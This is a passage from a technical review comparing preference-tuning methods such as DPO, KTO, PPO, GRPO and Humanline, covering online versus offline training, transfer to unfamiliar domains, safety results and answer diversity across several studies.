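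This kind of bias affects a comparison between two baselines less than a comparison between a baseline and the new method. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues developed KTO or DPO, and both teams tuned their baselines more than many others do. Still, limited tuning does the most harm to whichever baseline is harder to tune. Sun and colleagues' method is also an add-on for DPO and similar losses, so they had more reason to tune DPO well than to tune KTO well.

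### Tasks with checkable answers

KTO does better on some tests where answers can be checked against a known solution. When Meng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Mistral 7B, the KTO model solved 38.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the DPO model solved 21.8%. KTO's inventors had also found a large gap on this test. In Meng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, KTO led by 57.0% to 49.8% with PairRM's labels and by 66.4% to 54.5% with ArmoRM's. The methods were within two points in their other two settings.

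Part of KTO's advantage may come from changing the model less. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7% of the mathematics problems before this training. Both methods lowered that score, but KTO lowered it less. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off between chat and mathematics when they varied the learning rate for their own loss. On a separate version of the mathematics test, the lowest rate reduced the model's score only from 78.5% to 77.9%. The highest rate reduced it to 57.4% but gave much better chat results.

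A learning rate that is too low could explain KTO's smaller gains in chat and smaller losses in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the result on Mistral, where KTO raised the mathematics score from 28.1% to 38.5%.

In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. They tested the agents on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions each have a short, known answer.

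| Bathys model | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 49.5% (−4.0) | 57.0% (+3.5) |
| 27 billion parameters | 65.0% | 63.5% (−1.5) | 66.5% (+1.5) |

KTO's lead over DPO is 7.5 points on the smaller model and 3 on the larger one. With only 200 questions, the standard error of each gap is about 5 points if we treat the results as independent, so neither lead is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also caution that their figures don't establish significance.

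They describe the test as a comparison of training recipes, because the two methods used the same pool of searches in different forms. KTO learned from whole searches labelled good or bad, while DPO learned from pairs of a good search and a bad one. A good search had to finish, use its tools correctly and support its answer with evidence. Because this standard is absolute, the labels are closer to the data KTO was designed for than preference pairs split into separate examples are.

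The smaller agent got more questions right after KTO than after SFT, but it also ran out of time more often. This happened on 20.0% of questions after KTO, up from 9.5% after SFT, even though the training data labelled searches that ran out of time as bad.

DPO did better than KTO in another study of checkable tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They report that DPO consistently beat KTO in preliminary tests, so they used only DPO after that. Their later experiments varied the data but not the loss, so they can't show how much of DPO's advantage came from the loss.

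Results from Lee and colleagues suggest why KTO might struggle with split pairs. They paired solutions from two models, s1-7B and the smaller s1-3B, and always treated the larger model's solution as better. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the larger model's solutions with SFT made it worse, but training it on the pairs with DPO made it better, so the useful information was in the difference between the solutions. Splitting the pairs for KTO would label the larger model's solutions as good, even though imitating them made Nemotron-8B worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues described this problem.

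Lee and colleagues also varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions in each pair were right. DPO raised the model's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four combinations, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. So even in mathematics, a model learns from more than the final answer.

None of this settles which method gives better open-ended answers. A search agent that correctly names the year a film came out gets full marks even if it writes clumsily, while someone asking for advice also cares about tone, detail and whether the suggestions suit them. Tests of correctness and tests of open-ended answers can rank the same pair of models differently. In Meng and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B after SFT, KTO beat DPO by 17 points in mathematics but lost on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

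## Fixed data, fresh data and perceived probability

DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed set of answers, which researchers call offline training. In online training, such as PPO, the model learns from new answers it writes during training. Developers can also train with DPO and KTO online, using a reward model to judge the new answers. Online training usually produces better open-ended answers.

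This is surprising, because the reward model learns from the same recorded choices that offline training uses, and the new answers add no human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches produce the same model if training is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of rewards.

### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

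*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO beat DPO in all its tests, which ranged from dialogue to programming. The paper illustrates a weakness of DPO with three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, and the only recorded choice is for the first over the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the model never writes the second answer, so a model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes it, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO can't produce this model, because its drift penalty rules out answers that the reference model never writes. Real models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty only discourages answers that the reference model rarely writes.

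Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five datasets, and PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points over a broad set of benchmarks. PPO scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more, with the average score of the DPO models ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

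### The same loss on fixed and new answers

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their training answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the answers' source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. A large preference model, rather than people, labelled the data and judged the results. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better when the two models were equally far from the SFT model. The gap persisted with larger models and with a loss that doesn't compare pairs.

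Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst for the next round of training. The online and offline versions started from the same SFT model and took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, regardless of how much of the preference data they used.

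### Why new answers might help

One explanation is coverage. Offline DPO adjusts the probabilities of recorded answers and doesn't directly control what happens to the rest. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express coverage as a limit on how much more often a model writes any answer than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

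Song and colleagues prove that DPO reliably finds the best model only if this limit holds for every possible model. Online RLHF needs the limit to hold only for models close to the reference model, because it measures drift on the model's own new answers and can keep that drift small. They also tested a hybrid method that trains on recorded choices with DPO and uses new, unlabelled answers only to control drift. It beat DPO on summaries and chat, so new answers can help even without scores.

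Offline training needs more than the right answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues saved everything a model wrote during online training, shuffled it, and used it for offline training. Although the answers and labels were the same, on three of the four datasets the model did little better than with the original fixed data. Mild shuffling did no harm, which suggests that an answer is most useful while it resembles what the model currently writes. Fixed answers similar to the starting model's helped, but much better ones from a finished online model did not.

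Tang and colleagues also found that telling good answers from bad is a different skill from writing good ones. They used each model's implied rewards to predict which of two recorded answers had won. Offline models were right 60–70% of the time and online models less than half the time, yet the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate. A model can get better at predicting the winners of recorded pairs by changing the probabilities of answers it would almost never write.

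Swamy and colleagues offer a third explanation, that online training has a simpler search. Recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one, so a reward model may learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. Online training then only has to search the models that do well by that rule, while offline training searches all the models that could fit the choices. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model of the summariser's size.

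If this explanation is right, online training should help most with long answers that are hard to write but easy to judge, and should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training added only about one point. It added nothing when the score was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't calculate without that summary. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve, so this evidence is only suggestive.

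### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a simpler relative of PPO. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that methods of this kind differ mainly in how they estimate an answer's advantage, meaning how much better it is than average. PPO trains an extra network for this. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

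$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In GRPO, rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5 for four answers to the same prompt give advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. Dropping the extra network saves memory, but Lambert notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt. Like PPO, GRPO clips how much a single token can contribute once its probability has changed by a certain ratio.

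### Probability as people perceive it

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh explain the advantage of online training in terms of human utility. Humanline adds prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, which KTO left out.

Suppose a gamble has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. On average it pays $60, but most people would give it up for much less. Loss aversion is one reason. Another is that people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. Prospect theory represents this with the function

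$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For a gain, $a$ is the chance of doing at least that well. If $\gamma$ is 1, people perceive probabilities correctly, but for most people it is between 0 and 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, 0.61, a 1% chance feels like 5.5%. The weight of an outcome is $\Omega$ for the chance of doing at least that well minus $\Omega$ for the chance of doing better.

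Humanline then splits the winning part of the gamble into a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100. The chance of winning at least $50 is 80%, and the chance of winning $100 is 20%. Liu and colleagues suppose that someone perceives these chances as 80% and 30%.

| Prize | Actual probability | Weight in Humanline's illustration | Weight with $\gamma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
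| $50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In both cases the $100 prize gets more weight than its probability justifies and the $50 prize gets less. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, compares this to the way people focus on a jackpot.

For a language model, the outcome is an answer's implied reward, as in KTO. An extreme outcome is therefore an answer that training has made much more or much less likely. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use answers as often as people expect the model to give them. If $\omega$ is this perceived distribution, $Q$ is the one that supplies the training answers, and no answer's value exceeds $V$ in size, they prove that

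$$|u(\omega) - u(Q)| \le V\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $u$ is the average value under each distribution. The closer $Q$ is to human perception, the smaller the possible error. They argue that a model's own new answers are closer to human perception than answers from a weaker or stronger model, but they support this step with an illustration of the curves, not a proof. The bound also needs values to be limited in size. KTO's are, but DPO's can fall without limit.

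### Two changes to a loss

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into two changes that work with DPO, KTO and GRPO. The first is to update the reference model every $k$ steps, after calculating the loss but before adjusting the trained model, so the reference model stays slightly behind the trained one.

The second is to clip the ratio of each token's probabilities under the trained and reference models to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. If a token has become six times as likely, the loss treats the ratio as 4.48, and the token has no influence on that update.

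They tested the changes on Llama 3 8B Instruct with prompts from UltraFeedback. For the fixed data, a separate copy of the same model had written the answers. For online training, the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt, refreshing its data about every 32 steps. In both cases the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst answers, and the amount of training data was about the same. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1, with uncorrected rates in brackets.

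| Loss | Fixed answers | Fixed answers, with both changes | New answers | New answers, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

Without the changes, online training's corrected win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. The changes made the two roughly equal. For DPO, the gap fell from 6.9 points to 0.1, but the remaining gap has a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the runs as independent, so a true gap of three points is still possible.

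The uncorrected win rates are less favourable, especially for KTO, which gained only 0.6 points and stayed almost 5 points behind its online version. The changes made KTO's answers about 15% shorter, which the length correction offsets. When Gemma 2 9B wrote the answers in the fixed data instead, KTO with both changes produced longer answers and had an uncorrected win rate of 20.3%. The shortfall therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

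The source of the answers and the two changes mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO. On fixed answers, DPO led KTO by 0.7 points, while moving to new answers added 5.1 points for KTO and 6.9 for DPO. DPO was ahead in every column, but only its 4.1-point lead in the last column is more than two standard errors.

On the fixed answers, both methods used the learning rate that KTO's inventors recommend. The near-tie therefore fits the suspicion that low learning rates worsened KTO's results in the earlier benchmark studies, although this rate may have been too high for DPO. GRPO was also at a disadvantage, because its groups had only two answers and it couldn't use the size of the difference in reward.

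The changes also take less time than online training. Updating the reference model at every step made offline GRPO take about twice as long, but online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. Using fewer prompts can also make online training faster. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues choose the prompts the model seems likely to learn most from before generating any answers to them. This cut the computation to about a third without making training less effective.

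### Which change matters, and which data

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Clipping alone did about as poorly as ordinary offline training, while updating alone did not quite match online training. Updating every four steps worked as well as updating every step, but updating less often than that gave progressively worse results.

The timing of the reference model's update also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues tried an existing method that updates the reference model after adjusting the trained model, which makes the two identical, and it did much worse. But that version updated the reference model only every 1,024 steps, so timing wasn't the only difference.

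The changes can't make up for unsuitable data. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma 2 27B on fixed answers from two smaller models.

| Training data for Gemma 2 27B | Corrected for length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Answers by Llama 3 8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| The same, with both changes | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Answers by Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| The same, with both changes | 67.5 | 61.4 |
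| New answers by the model itself | 66.5 | 74.2 |

Switching from Llama's answers to Gemma's helped about as much as making both changes to the loss. With Llama's answers, the modified loss was still 10 points behind online training after the length correction. With Gemma's answers, it caught up after the correction but was almost 13 points behind without it, or about six standard errors.

Liu and colleagues found that they could predict whether fixed answers will work by checking how likely the untrained model is to write each token. The quarter of the data with the least likely answers gave significantly worse results than the rest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that fixed answers help most when they resemble the starting model's own.

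### Human perception or better optimisation

Nobody has shown that these changes work because they match human perception. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probability of a model's answers in the same way as the probability of winning money. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but say that measuring perceptions over so many possible answers isn't feasible. They chose the clipping range because it worked best in their experiments, and it is close to the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues had used with offline PPO only to keep training stable.

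The proofs don't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues argue that for long answers, a perceived probability is roughly the true probability raised to the power $\gamma$. To imitate this, they propose drawing each token from the reference model and keeping it with a probability proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\gamma}$. But the tokens that survive then follow a different distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma} = \pi_\theta^{\,\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}$$

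If the reference model is only one update behind, this is almost the same as $\pi_\theta$, the model's actual probabilities, so very little of the human distortion remains.

They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a more general version of this rule. Clipping appears only in the limit where the general rule's parameters grow without bound, whereas the version meant to represent human perception keeps $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that clipping resembles human perception. In their experiments, the random rule did no better than plain clipping.

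Optimisation could explain the results more simply. With a fixed reference model, implied rewards grow during training, and examples lose influence as the value curve flattens. If the reference model is always one step behind, implied rewards probably stay small and every example keeps nearly its full weight. For example, if one update widens the gap between two implied rewards by 1, DPO's weight on the pair falls only from 0.5 to 0.475 with $\beta = 0.1$. KTO's weight on an answer whose implied reward is 1 above the reference point is 0.246 instead of 0.25 with $\beta = 0.25$. The different shapes of the two value curves then hardly matter, which may be why the same changes help both methods.

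Other evidence fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues had already found, without appealing to human perception, that gradually updating the reference model was important for PPO. In *Humanline*, the changes also helped with mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. A small model trained with modified GRPO went 64 times longer between batches of new answers and still solved 59.3% of test problems, the same as with ordinary online training. In that experiment, updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, so the best schedule depends on how stable the training is.

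In Humanline's comparison of online and offline training, the online versions also updated their reference model each time they generated new answers, while the ordinary offline versions never did. Some of the apparent benefit of new answers may therefore come from the updates. The updates can't explain all of the benefit in general, because Tang and colleagues found a gap between online and offline training even when both used the same fixed reference model.

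Researchers could separate the explanations by asking people how likely they think a model is to give particular answers, then setting the clipping range from those estimates. If that range worked better than equally wide ranges chosen without human data, the case for the perception explanation would be much stronger.

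## Performance on subjects not seen in training

Developers often have human feedback on one subject and users who ask about another. Most of the experiments so far tested models on prompts fairly similar to those used in training, so they give little evidence about this case. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied it in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two pretrained models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B, with SFT and five feedback objectives: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO.

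In each of the three tests, the human feedback came from a source domain. The target domain supplied prompts and example answers, but no human judgements of those answers.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Win rate against the human-written summary |
| Answers to questions | Reddit's AskEngineers forum | Reddit's AskCulinary forum | Win rate against the reply people preferred |
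| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | Share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool doesn't flag |

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries and answers, with the order within each pair randomized. To check its judgments, three people per forum compared 60 pairs of answers. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. Agreement corrected for chance was modest, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.55 between judge and annotator and 0.25 to 0.30 between annotators. The check didn't cover summaries, where DPO and KTO differed most in win rate.

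They measure transfer by the generalisation gap, the score on the source domain minus the score on the target domain:

$$G = W_{\text{source}} - W_{\text{target}}$$

The gap also depends on how hard the comparison answers are to beat. Before any SFT or feedback training, Llama won 45.0% of summary comparisons on Reddit posts and only 16.0% on news, already a gap of 29 points.

### From Reddit posts to news

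The usual recipe is SFT on Reddit summaries followed by training on Reddit feedback. The table shows how Llama then did on both domains.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
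| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

DPO did better than KTO in both domains, and the two methods had similar gaps. Karouzos and colleagues give KTO's gap as 38.00 in their discussion, but that figure is for KTO without SFT. The comparable figure is 29.96.

Most of each gap was already there after SFT. DPO added about 8 points to it and KTO about 6. A more direct way to compare transfer is to ask what share of the improvement on Reddit carried over to news:

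$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{W_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{target}}^{\text{SFT}}}{W_{\text{source}} - W_{\text{source}}^{\text{SFT}}}$$

DPO gained 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so its gain on news was 73% of its gain on Reddit. KTO gained 21.5 and 15.0, or 70%. By this measure the two methods transfer almost equally well, and DPO leads on news because it improved more overall. The measure is rough, since a point may be harder to gain near 90% than near 60%.

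DPO and GRPO have practically the same win rates on news, 58.09 and 58.78, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO transfer poorly. They contrast DPO's gap between Reddit and news with GRPO's 3.79, but GRPO's gap is smaller because it did much worse on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative for a similar reason, as training lowered its Reddit win rate from 59.57 to 44.30. On these results, a developer who serves news readers has little reason to prefer online training to DPO, although KTO was 7 to 9 points behind all three.

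A small gap between Reddit and news can also mean that training achieved nothing. After the same recipe, OLMo won 40.74% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.70% on news with DPO, and 40.88% and 39.64% with KTO. The untrained OLMo had won 41.78% and 39.14%. With SFT on news instead, DPO reached 91.00% on Reddit and 60.40% on news, so its news summaries were far better even though the gap grew from about −1 point to more than 30.

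### Changing the training data

Karouzos and colleagues tried several ways of preparing the models for news. The next table gives win rates on news, with the gaps in brackets. In the first four rows, the feedback was still about Reddit summaries.

| Data used for SFT | Llama, DPO | Llama, KTO | OLMo, DPO | OLMo, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 (46.9) | 41.0 (38.0) | 40.1 (1.0) | 40.0 (1.4) |
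| Reddit | 58.1 (31.8) | 51.1 (30.0) | 41.7 (−1.0) | 39.6 (1.2) |
| Reddit and news | 68.5 (19.2) | 55.4 (5.5) | 66.9 (20.9) | 62.1 (15.3) |
| News | 56.8 (11.0) | 56.4 (8.6) | 60.4 (30.6) | 58.7 (18.7) |
| Machine-written news summaries, also used as feedback | 78.5 (17.3) | 83.0 (12.4) | 72.3 (7.9) | 70.2 (8.1) |

DPO usually produced the better news summaries, with a higher win rate than KTO in eight of the ten comparisons. Ranking the methods by gap would still favour KTO, which has the smaller gap in seven.

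KTO's smallest gap between Reddit and news win rates on Llama was 5.5 points, after SFT on both domains. The gap was small because KTO left the model almost unchanged. SFT alone had produced win rates of 61.6% on Reddit and 57.3% on news, and KTO lowered both slightly, while DPO raised them to 87.7% and 68.5%.

The training data mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO. Changing the data moved Llama's win rate on news by 40 points with DPO and 42 with KTO. The largest difference between the two methods on the same data was 13 points.

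Some of the differences between rows are hard to explain. Adding news to OLMo's SFT raised DPO's win rate on Reddit from 40.7% to 87.8%, and KTO's rose similarly, although a model shouldn't need news articles to learn from feedback on Reddit posts. ORPO reached 67.3% on Reddit from the Reddit-only SFT, so a model could learn something from that data. The Reddit-only DPO and KTO runs may have failed for some technical reason, and the results have no error bars to show variation between runs.

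The sequence of training steps also had a large effect. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit, then DPO. Its win rate on news was 65.6%, compared with 56.8% without the Reddit SFT. They suggest that the extra step prepared the model for the Reddit feedback. With SFT alone, training on news first and Reddit second gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%.

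### Learning from a larger model's summaries

Pseudo-labelling produced the highest win rates. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote three summaries of each news article. Karouzos and colleagues assumed that each machine-written summary was better than the human-written one that came with the article, rather than using human judgements. They used these pairs to train with DPO, and the same summaries labelled good or bad to train with KTO.

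This closely matches the test, in which GPT-5-nano compares the trained model's summary with a human-written one. GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's summary in 96.5% of 200 sampled pairs. A small model that learns to imitate the larger one will therefore get a high win rate, whether or not people would prefer its summaries.

With all the training examples, neither KTO nor DPO beat SFT on news. Llama won 83.4% of comparisons after SFT on the machine-written summaries, 83.0% after KTO and 78.5% after DPO. Using a tenth of the examples changed the win rates little, to 84.4% for KTO and 77.1% for DPO.

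### Engineers' answers to cooking questions

Win rates changed much less between engineering and cooking, perhaps because clear, direct advice does well on both forums. After SFT and feedback on engineering, Llama's win rate rose from 60.7% on engineering to 61.5% on cooking with DPO, but fell from 61.0% to 59.0% with KTO. OLMo's fell by 2.7 points with DPO and 4.2 with KTO.

Neither DPO nor KTO has a consistent advantage on cooking. Across both models and all five kinds of training data, DPO averaged 61.7% and KTO 61.1%. The two largest differences were both on Llama, where KTO led by 7.5 points after SFT on both forums and DPO led by 6.4 points after SFT on cooking alone.

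These small gaps are weak evidence that what the models learned from feedback transfers well. Llama won 61.4% of cooking comparisons before any of this training and 61.5% after DPO, which is almost no gain. OLMo reached 64.4% after SFT on engineering, then fell to 57.5% with DPO and 58.6% with KTO.

The judge also missed a change in style. One user asked why cooks put celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would work instead. When Llama was trained with DPO on engineering answers alone, its answer was that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking and keep dripping fat from smoking or catching fire. When SFT also included cooking answers, its answer was about stock, herbs and gravy. None of the replies that Karouzos and colleagues print, including the human one, answers the question about string beans.

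The researchers found that GPT-5-nano often rated engineering-style answers as helpful, so they wrote a domain-aware version of its instructions. In this version, the judge acts as a culinary expert and assesses whether a reply is accurate and useful, sounds like a professional cook, uses common kitchen terms and avoids engineering jargon. This judge can detect a loss of style that the ordinary one misses, but it can also penalise a correct explanation for its vocabulary, even if the person asking would have found the explanation useful.

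### Safety

KTO's best results were on safety. Before training on feedback, OLMo's answers passed the moderation tool for 35.9% of cybercrime requests and 48.2% of requests about violence. The feedback used for the next table was all about cybercrime.

| Data used for OLMo's SFT | DPO, cybercrime | DPO, violence | KTO, cybercrime | KTO, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.20 | 58.12 | 74.52 | 76.49 |
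| Both categories | 82.72 | 65.65 | 70.94 | 64.99 |
| Violence | 74.89 | 60.77 | 71.45 | 59.31 |

Without SFT, KTO was about 18 points ahead of DPO on violence, which fits the KTO paper's finding that KTO needs SFT less than DPO does. With SFT on both categories or on violence alone, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other on violence, so users asking about it would have seen almost no difference. DPO had a larger gap between the two categories because it did better on cybercrime.

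KTO was less dependable on Llama. It scored 70.5% on violence without SFT but 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime, barely above the untrained model's 32.9%. Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO for safety-critical uses when no machine-written training data is available, but a developer would need to check that SFT hadn't removed the benefit.

The moderation tool checks only for unsafe content. A model that refused every request or wrote harmless nonsense would get a perfect score, so the test doesn't measure whether safe answers are useful.

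Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also tested whether safety training carries over. Their tests included ordinary requests that a model shouldn't refuse. They trained the original LLaMA 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2 on general instructions mixed with safety examples. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers against reference answers, and its judgments on harmful requests matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

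| Test requests | LLaMA, DPO | LLaMA, KTO | Qwen2, DPO | Qwen2, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the safety training | 1.5% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| BeaverTails | 11.0% | 28.6% | 42.4% | 16.9% |
| DataAdvisor | 2.4% | 34.3% | 42.1% | 15.8% |

DPO was much safer than KTO with unfamiliar requests on LLaMA, but KTO was much safer on Qwen2. These differences are far larger than sampling error, given 700 requests in BeaverTails and 1,000 in DataAdvisor. Which method is safer seems to depend on the starting model or the details of training, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. Both methods refused at most about 2% of ordinary requests, so wrongful refusals don't explain the reversal.

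On LLaMA, DPO and KTO were nearly equal in factual accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. DPO's answers were at least as accurate as the reference answers on 66.2% of AlpacaEval's instructions, and KTO's on 66.9%. On a set of harder instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 85.8%. Both differences are well within sampling error. DPO's answers tended to be longer. They were at least as concise as the references on 25.6% of AlpacaEval's instructions, compared with 31.9% for KTO. However, the judge agreed with people on conciseness only 63% of the time.

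### Variety of answers

Feedback training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared the stages of RLHF on summarisation and instruction following, using two pretrained models. Models trained with RLHF did better than SFT models on unfamiliar prompts, especially those very different from the training prompts, but their answers were much less varied.

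Karouzos and colleagues used the same approach to measure variety. They had each Llama model summarise 500 news articles 16 times, converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how similar each pair was. If $e_i$ stands for summary $i$ and $K = 16$, semantic diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen identical summaries would score zero.

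| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, feedback on Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Machine-written news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With Reddit data alone, KTO raised the SFT model's win rate on news by 15 points and kept most of its variety. DPO raised the win rate by 22 points but lost almost half the variety. KTO also kept more variety than DPO after SFT on both domains, but in that case KTO had hardly changed the model.

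Variety isn't always desirable in a news summary. The study also compared how often summaries of the same article contradict and support each other, with a score above 1 meaning more contradiction than support. After training on Reddit alone, KTO scored 1.07 and DPO scored 0.95, so some of KTO's extra variety may be inconsistent facts. The same variety in meaning would be more useful in stories or lists of ideas.

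Training on the larger model's summaries with SFT, DPO or KTO removed almost all variety and made summaries of different articles alike. Karouzos and colleagues show summaries by DPO-trained models of articles about food fads, the Greek island of Kefalonia and video technology in football. After training on Reddit feedback, the model began the food summary by calling some fads "worth a try" and others "bonkers". After training on the machine-written summaries, all three summaries began with "The article discusses" and continued similarly.

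An exact search found this template's phrases in about 10% of the model's summaries, close to the larger model's 10.5%. They appeared in only about 0.2% of both human-written summaries and summaries from models trained on Reddit. The judge did not detect the pattern because it evaluated one article at a time, and each summary was fluent on its own. A reader who saw several in a row would probably notice. Win rates can therefore rise while a model's writing becomes monotonous, which is a serious drawback for open-ended work.

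### Whether either objective transfers better

KTO's smaller gains, smaller gaps and greater variety could all be because training changed the model less. The January 2026 version of the study gives a learning rate of 0.000001 for both DPO and KTO. The later version lists 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000008 for KTO, but reports the same results for summaries and questions. If the later figures are right, DPO's learning rate was 12.5 times KTO's, although KTO usually needs the higher rate. In both versions, KTO's rate is well below the one its inventors recommend. The researchers used LoRA, which may need different rates, but nothing suggests that they used the best rate for KTO.

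Janiak and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for both methods but set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, so their results also don't isolate the effect of the loss.

A fairer test would compare DPO and KTO versions that have the same win rate on the source domain, chosen from several saved during training. If one then did better on the target domain, the difference couldn't come simply from having learned more. Repeating the test with several random seeds and in both directions, such as news to Reddit and Reddit to news, would show whether the result is general. Karouzos and colleagues tested each task in only one direction and only in English.

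Both studies also trained models with KTO on labels derived from pairs of answers, so they don't show whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual answers would help a model on new subjects.

The evidence doesn't show that either DPO or KTO generalises better. After training on Reddit feedback, DPO models usually wrote better news summaries than KTO models. But in the standard recipe they were also better on Reddit, and about the same share of each method's improvement carried over to news. The two methods were about equal on cooking questions, and on safety the better method depended on the starting model and the SFT data. A developer expecting unfamiliar prompts would probably gain more from adding suitable examples to the training data than from switching between DPO and KTO.

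## What optimising for real users' ratings does

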